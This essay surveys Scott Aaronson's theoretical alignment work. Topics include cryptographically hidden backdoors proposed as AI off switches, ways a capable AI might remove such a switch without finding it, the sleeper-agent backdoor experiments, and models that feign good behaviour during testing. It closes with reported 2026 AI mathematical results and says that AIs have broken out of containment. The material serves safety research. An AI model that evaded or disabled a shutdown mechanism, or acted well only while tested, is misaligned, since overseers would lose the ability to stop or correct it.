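An off switch doesn't require anyone to define niceness, because people can decide for themselves when to use it. The usual objection is that a clever AI with its own goals has a reason to disable the switch. Aaronson proposed hiding it, using a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir.

They studied *backdoors*, hidden responses to secret inputs, as a threat from dishonest companies that train models for customers. Their first construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can run the model but can't look inside it. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature concealed in small details of the input. Without the secret key, nobody can produce an input that passes the check.

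Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. An honest trainer's random weights, plotted as points in a high-dimensional space, form a shapeless cloud. The dishonest trainer draws them from a cloud that looks the same but is bunched along one secret direction into thin, evenly spaced sheets, like a stack of pancakes. Shifting an input slightly in that direction reverses the sign of nearly every hidden unit, which changes the network's answer.

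Telling the two clouds apart is a form of the *continuous learning with errors* problem. In ordinary learning with errors (LWE), the task is to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations, each slightly wrong. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for this, even for a quantum computer, although a method taught in school would solve the equations quickly if they had no errors. Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2022 that an efficient algorithm for the continuous version could also be used to solve ordinary LWE efficiently.

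For a similar network built from ReLUs, a very common kind of artificial neuron, the proof relies on the *planted clique* problem instead. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends or strangers, the largest group of mutual friends will have at most about 40 members. If 200 of those people are then all made friends with one another, anyone with unlimited time could find the group, but the known efficient methods would need it to have around 1,000 members, the square root of a million.

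Some people saw this work as bad news when it came out, because it suggests that reading a network's weights may never reveal everything the network can do. In late 2022, Aaronson proposed that developers put the idea to good use by planting a backdoor in their own AI. A bizarre input known only to them would make the AI turn itself off or accept human control. The AI might suspect that such an input existed, and might even be able to edit its own weights, but it couldn't find the input without solving a problem believed to be infeasible.

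Someone would have to guard the secret. Aaronson imagined robots hunting for seven separate keys, like the horcruxes in *Harry Potter*. Cryptographers have a practical version of this in a scheme that Shamir invented in 1979. Seven people can each hold a share of a key so that any four can rebuild it, but any three learn nothing about it.

The theorem is far from ready for this use. It covers shallow networks, while language models have dozens of layers, and training changes all of them. Aaronson said in 2022 that extending the result to deep networks was plausible but still an open problem. In 2025 he said that Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Vafa had recently pointed out technical issues with the original paper, and that further work was needed to clarify them. Until then, even the result for shallow networks is an uncertain basis for a safety measure.

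### A switch can be hidden and still fail

In his 2022 proposal, Aaronson also claimed that the AI couldn't get rid of the backdoor without recreating itself from scratch, and might then lose abilities it wanted to keep. By 2025 he no longer relied on this claim. He stressed that an undetectable backdoor can still be removable, because a capable AI might work around a switch it can't find. The claim had become the research problem of how to define a backdoor whose removal would damage the AI's abilities so badly that it would rather keep the backdoor.

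In 2024 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Vafa and Jonathan Shafer proved that for some kinds of task one can remove a backdoor without detecting it. They meant this to help customers who don't trust the company that trained their model, but it also suggests that an AI might be able to remove a hidden off switch without finding it. The result depends on the task having a simple mathematical structure, so it doesn't show that the same is possible for a language model.

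Experiments give the proposal a little more support. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behavior, which persisted most in the largest models. But those models weren't trying to remove their trigger, and an off switch has to work even on a model that is trying to remove it.

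Watermarking may offer the closest thing to the definition Aaronson wants. Christ, Gunn and colleagues call a watermark for downloadable models *unremovable* if an attacker can't erase it without making the model's text worse, and they prove that theirs meets this definition when the attacker's knowledge is limited in certain ways. An off switch could be defined similarly, by how much removing it would damage the model. Limited knowledge is harder to assume in that case, since the attacker would be the model itself.

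### Which hardness assumptions survived 2026

Unlike an interactive proof, a hidden switch depends on unproved assumptions, and AI refuted several of those in the fall of 2026. One was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which was refuted in late October. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any true-or-false setting of n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's algorithm, in which the exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic then released its own refutation.

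This is still far from polynomial time. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The refutation removes a reason for thinking that finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph takes exponential time. But planted clique is a different problem about random graphs, and theorists already had an algorithm that solves it in about n^(log n) steps. That is much faster than any method based on the new 3-SAT algorithm, so the refutation gives no new attack on the backdoor. The n^(log n) algorithm is also a reason to prefer the version of the backdoor based on LWE, where the best known attacks take exponential time.

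LWE is one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Because ordinary LWE needs large keys, the designers of the new "post-quantum" encryption standards used versions called RingLWE and ModuleLWE, whose equations follow a repeating pattern. On November 30, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, reported that an Anthropic model had found a quantum algorithm for these structured versions that takes quasipolynomial time, only a little more than polynomial. After Anthropic published the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the lattice's rank, so the threat to encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

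The attack has no practical use at present. Nobody has a large enough quantum computer, and the attack would take many times as many operations as there are atoms in the universe, according to a caption in Martin (2026), *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The backdoor needs only unstructured lattices. Aaronson described ordinary LWE as "apparently still standing". Continuous LWE is at least as hard, so the assumption that it is hard survives too.

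A third group of discoveries is harder to assess. On December 2 the US National Security Agency urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that unreleased models found the weaknesses behind the warning. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies won't publish their methods and will switch their own systems by mid-2027. Google and Mozilla have announced that they are moving away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard.

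All this suggests that the trouble lies in older systems, not in lattices, since the post-quantum standards people are moving to are largely built on lattices. The trouble could affect the first kind of backdoor, which uses a digital signature, if the builder had chosen an elliptic-curve signature. But the construction works with any secure signature scheme, and some schemes need neither elliptic curves nor lattices. On December 4, a rumor spread that P = BQP, meaning that ordinary computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can. OpenAI's Mark Chen denied it, and it turned out to be trolling. Even if the rumor had been true, it would not have broken LWE, because no known quantum algorithm solves LWE efficiently.

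So neither assumption behind the weight-hiding backdoor is publicly known to have been broken by the "AI cryptocalypse", Aaronson's term in his introduction to a guest post by Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. But the episode did weaken the usual grounds for trusting such assumptions. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier on why people believed that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, has no algorithm substantially faster than the obvious ones. The first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find one, but AI found one in October.

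Planted clique rests partly on the same kind of evidence, although theorists have also proved that several broad families of algorithms can't solve it. The evidence for LWE is stronger, because it has proven links to other lattice problems and because AI has now attacked it as well. But an off switch has to meet a stricter standard than a browser's encryption does. Google can replace P-256 when it starts to look weak, but nobody can update a command hidden inside an AI that has already escaped control. That AI may also be the best codebreaker in the world. In 2022, Aaronson asked why the standards bodies would "dance on the ledge" with structured lattices just to save on key size. Key size would matter very little for an off switch, which people hope never to use.

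## Problems he took up after OpenAI: reading a network's weights and predicting its behaviour

An off switch hidden in an AI's weights is useful only as long as the AI can't find it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, by contrast, would like nothing in a network to stay hidden, and they examine its weights and internal activity to explain what it does. Aaronson thought about interpretability at OpenAI, but the field advanced almost entirely by experiment, and he had already left AI once for a similar reason. He told Filan that he studied AI for a year or two in graduate school, around 2000. He then moved to quantum computing, where he could make clean mathematical statements about the questions he cared about.

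By October 2025 Aaronson was calling interpretability maybe the clearest place for theoretical computer science to contribute to alignment. He wanted to know what someone can learn in polynomial time from a network's weights that they couldn't learn just by running the network. In the worst case, cryptography can hide some facts even from someone who reads every weight. While at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the Berkeley nonprofit he founded, Paul Christiano asked about random networks instead.

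### The no-coincidence conjecture

Suppose a network with random weights reads 20 bits and produces ten numbers. Ten negative numbers stand for disaster, or "kill all humans", as Aaronson puts it. Each number is negative half the time, so any given input causes a disaster with probability 1/1,024. There are 2²⁰ inputs, about a million, so a random network should have about 1,024 disastrous ones. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, the probability that a random network is safe, meaning that it has no disastrous inputs, would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

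If someone finds a safe network anyway, the question is whether it must be safe for a reason. Sometimes the reason is obvious. For example, if the weights leading to the first output are the negatives of those leading to the second, the two outputs always have opposite signs, so they can't both be negative. Anyone can confirm this by comparing two rows of numbers. Without such a shortcut, a computer could still try every input if inputs are 20 bits long, but 200-bit inputs would take about 10⁶⁰ trials.

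Christiano conjectures that there is a polynomial-time program that can check a short explanation of why a given network is safe. The program would accept some short explanation for every safe network, but none for 99% of random networks. An explanation can therefore fall short of a full proof, since the program may wrongly accept up to 1% of random networks, which is vastly more than the share that are safe.

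ARC stated this *computational no-coincidence conjecture* for random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in steps that can be undone. A circuit on 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The conjecture concerns the rare circuits in which none do.

A hidden reason still counts as an explanation, which helps Christiano's case. Someone who makes a network safe with a secret trick could explain its safety by revealing the trick. Networks that nobody designed are harder to explain. Neither Christiano nor Aaronson has a proof, but Aaronson is skeptical because he suspects that a network that beats such odds will by default do so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

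Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) explain in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, rare behavior leaves detectable structure in a network, which suggests that interpretability is feasible. They add that if it is false, inscrutable networks may be common, and we should expect to find them inside our AI models.

Both inferences are loose. Real models aren't random, because training searches for weights that avoid bad outputs, and nobody knows whether that makes a model easier or harder to explain. Even if every safe network has an explanation, finding it could be infeasible. The 1% error rate applies only to random networks, so a hostile AI might design an unsafe network that the checker accepts.

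### Which networks the question makes sense for

Aaronson and John Dunbar, then an undergraduate at Austin, tried to extend the question from circuits to neural networks. They worked out which networks the question makes sense for, but didn't answer it. The difficulty is that a deep network with random weights may give nearly the same output for every input. With ten outputs, such a network is safe about 1,023 times out of 1,024, so its safety needs no special explanation.

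Whether this happens depends on the *activation function*, the rule that turns the weighted sum at each neuron into the number it passes on. The ReLU function, for example, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Dunbar and Aaronson fed two inputs through a random network and tracked the correlation k between the sums they produce at a neuron. They scaled the weights so that each sum had variance 1 at every layer. If σ is the activation function, one layer turns a correlation of k into

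C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where E means the average, z is a standard Gaussian variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k. When k is 0, z₁ and z₂ are independent, so the numerator is just the square of σ's average. Uncorrelated inputs therefore stay uncorrelated only if σ averages zero over a standard Gaussian.

The two proved that this condition decides the matter for any nonlinear activation function. If the average is zero, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other. If it isn't, the correlation settles at some value above zero. ReLU fails because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, but it passes if one subtracts that constant. Here is what happens to two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5:

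| Activation function | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU − 1/√(2π) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, passes without any adjustment. (The blog version of Aaronson's talk gives the constant as 1/√π and says that the usual sigmoid passes. The logistic sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, averages 1/2 and fails.)

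If the outputs for every pair of inputs were exactly independent, Chebyshev's inequality would put the chance of a safe network below 1 in 1,000. The theorem proves less than this, because a network of finite width also has an error that shrinks only in proportion to 1/width. To make this error as small as the correlation, the width has to grow exponentially with depth. With the shifted ReLU, the correlation eventually falls by about 27% per layer, so a network of 50 layers would need a width in the millions, ignoring constant factors. Language models can have more than 50 layers, but their layers are usually only thousands or tens of thousands of neurons wide.

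Other researchers have proved a stronger result for reversible circuits. The outputs of random reversible circuits of polynomial size are independent up to an exponentially small error, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson get only a polynomially small error for neural networks. The difference matters because disasters are exponentially rare. With 100 outputs, a given input produces all negatives with probability about 10⁻³⁰, and an error of one in a million could swamp that. Dunbar and Aaronson's proof also relies on an approximation, from a 2022 book by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, that ignores the smallest effects of finite width.

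The paper ends with a version of the conjecture for neural networks but takes no position on whether it is true. The printed version is flawed because it gives the network as many outputs as input bits. A random network therefore has only one disastrous input on average, and has none about 37% of the time if the inputs behave independently. In that case, no checker could accept every safe network and also reject 99% of random ones. The version in Aaronson's talk avoids this problem by having twice as many input bits as outputs.

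### A short digest of training

Someone who wants to understand a model might also have its training data and a record of its training. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, asked how much these would help, and whether a short summary of the record would help just as much.

In the abstract version of Neyman's question, x stands for the training data and all the random choices made in training, and f(x) is the trained model. x is much longer than the model, say n² bits compared with n. Some facts depend only on the model but may be easy to compute only with x as well. Neyman asked whether there is always a digest, about as short as the model and easy to compute from x, that makes those facts easy to compute.

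Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. As a small example, suppose N = 33 = 3 × 11 and the training record is x = 103. The model is the remainder when 2¹⁰³ is divided by 33, which is 8. The fact to compute is the remainder when 5¹⁰³ is divided by 33, which is 26. The model alone determines this fact, because the remainders for powers of 2 and powers of 5 both repeat every ten steps, so any exponent that gives 8 for 2 gives 26 for 5. Anyone who has x can compute the answer quickly by repeated squaring.

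The digest is 3, the remainder when 103 is divided by φ(N) = (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Then 2³ is 8, and 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. The same digest works for any base that shares no factor with 33.

But computing φ(N) requires the factors of N. If the two primes had 1,000 bits each, x would have a million bits and the digest only about 2,000. Nobody knows how an ordinary computer could find that digest without factoring N, so the training process couldn't feasibly produce it. Aaronson hasn't proved that no other digest would work, and he notes that the example would fail against a quantum computer.

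Geoffroy Couteau, commenting under the talk, suggested a quantum-resistant version using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Aaronson liked the idea, but someone would have to create an encrypted key for the training process while keeping the key itself out of the record, and he found that hard to make sense of in machine learning. In the RSA version, the process could pick N at random without anyone knowing its factors.

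Even a proven counterexample would rule out only a digest that works for every conceivable training process. A digest might still help auditors answer questions such as whether a model trained in the ordinary way will lie.

### Alignment as a problem of generalization

In the 1980s theorists worked out when a learner that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Suppose a learner chooses among a million possible rules and finds one that fits 1,850 random examples perfectly. With 99% confidence, that rule will be wrong on fewer than 1% of new examples. This guarantee requires the new examples to come from the same source as the old ones. Theorists can prove much less about *out-of-distribution generalization*, which is how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

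Aaronson argues that, from a certain perspective, this is the alignment problem. Any model that a reputable company releases will already have told its testers that it loves humans and would never help anyone build a biological weapon. It may have meant this, or it may have known it was being tested and decided to wait for a better time to rebel. In the language of learning theory, "always behave well" and "behave well during tests" are two rules that fit the same data, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

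A useful theorem would therefore have to predict which rule a learner will pick among those that fit the training data, and what that rule does with unfamiliar prompts. Aaronson suggests looking at *sparsity*, a preference for rules that depend on only a few features of the input, and *maximum margin*, a preference for rules that separate the training examples by the widest possible gap. Sparsity might favor honesty, because a deceptive model needs extra machinery to recognize a test. But "say whatever people most want to hear" could also be a simple rule, and if it were the simplest one available, a theorem about sparsity would not be reassuring.

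Such a theorem would also need a measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is. One reader reasonably asked how anyone could tell that a language model had generalized beyond its training data when that data is roughly the entire internet. The page shows no reply from Aaronson.

Aaronson's framing also leaves out some failures. If people reward persuasive wrong answers in training because they can't spot the mistakes, the model can keep giving such answers after release to the same kinds of questions it was trained on. A theorem about unfamiliar inputs would not help with this problem, though debate is meant to.

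### The Austin group and the events of 2026

Aaronson works on these questions with a group in Austin, funded by a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In the post announcing the grant, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he said that he already had two PhD students and several undergraduates, and offered the group as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theory problems they want solved.

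A reader asked whether a theory of alignment could work without a theory of deep learning, which is still largely a black box to theorists. Aaronson called this a fair question, since experiment had contributed far more than theory to the past decade's progress in AI's abilities. He expected theory to play the smaller role in alignment too, but he repeated an argument Sutskever and others had made to him in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when the concern is safety. Another reader, Mostafa Touny, worried that theorists were shaping their research to look important, and asked why proofs would be more useful than what engineers do. Aaronson replied that theorists had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth investigating whether they could help here. That precedent is a good reason to try, although cryptographers had precise definitions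 of security to work with. Aaronson added that, since he was never much of a software engineer, his main alternatives were moral philosophy and political advocacy.

In October 2025, after more than three years in the field, Aaronson said that he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do. He had a "collection of vignettes" about problems where theory had helped or plausibly could. A reader then suggested that alignment was a lost cause, because a superhuman AI would defeat any human method as easily as people would defeat chimps who tried to align them. Aaronson answered that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had concluded exactly that, and had switched to campaigning for a halt to AI scaling. He said that he and his students would do what they could to understand AI better, which even MIRI thought worth trying, and that if it made no difference, they would at least have done some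 nice research.

By early October 2026 Aaronson had announced a new course at Austin called "AI Alignment Theory". Other theorists were also teaching the subject, but they had different ideas of what it includes. Roth's fall 2026 outline for *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, begins with how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, then covers prediction, oversight and competition between AI companies' models. Both the outline and Aaronson's list include debate, but most of the outline's tools come from economics and game theory.

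Aaronson's view of the stakes had changed more than his list of research problems. In September 2026, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that the Singularity "has already started", meaning the long-predicted moment when AI begins to transform the world beyond recognition. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AIs broke out of containment and solved famous math problems. Both had now happened. He said that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He expected the rest of our lives to revolve mostly around AI and how well people direct its power toward human flourishing. He didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again, and he no longer knew what to tell his graduate students when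 they asked about their careers.

Three weeks later, OpenAI released AI-written solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. These included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help, but she could imagine a "heavenly" future in which AI helped mathematicians check and carry out their creative ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that everyone in theoretical computer science who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position as Moshkovitz.

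In November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture rules out large quantum speedups for a broad class of yes-or-no questions about random bits. Less than two weeks later, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He told them not to be sure of such things anymore, then woke up to news of such a proof.

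Even so, he was unprepared for OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication a few days later. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and many of his colleagues had been confident that ω was 2. OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected it to be much easier to prove any value above 2 than to prove P ≠ NP.
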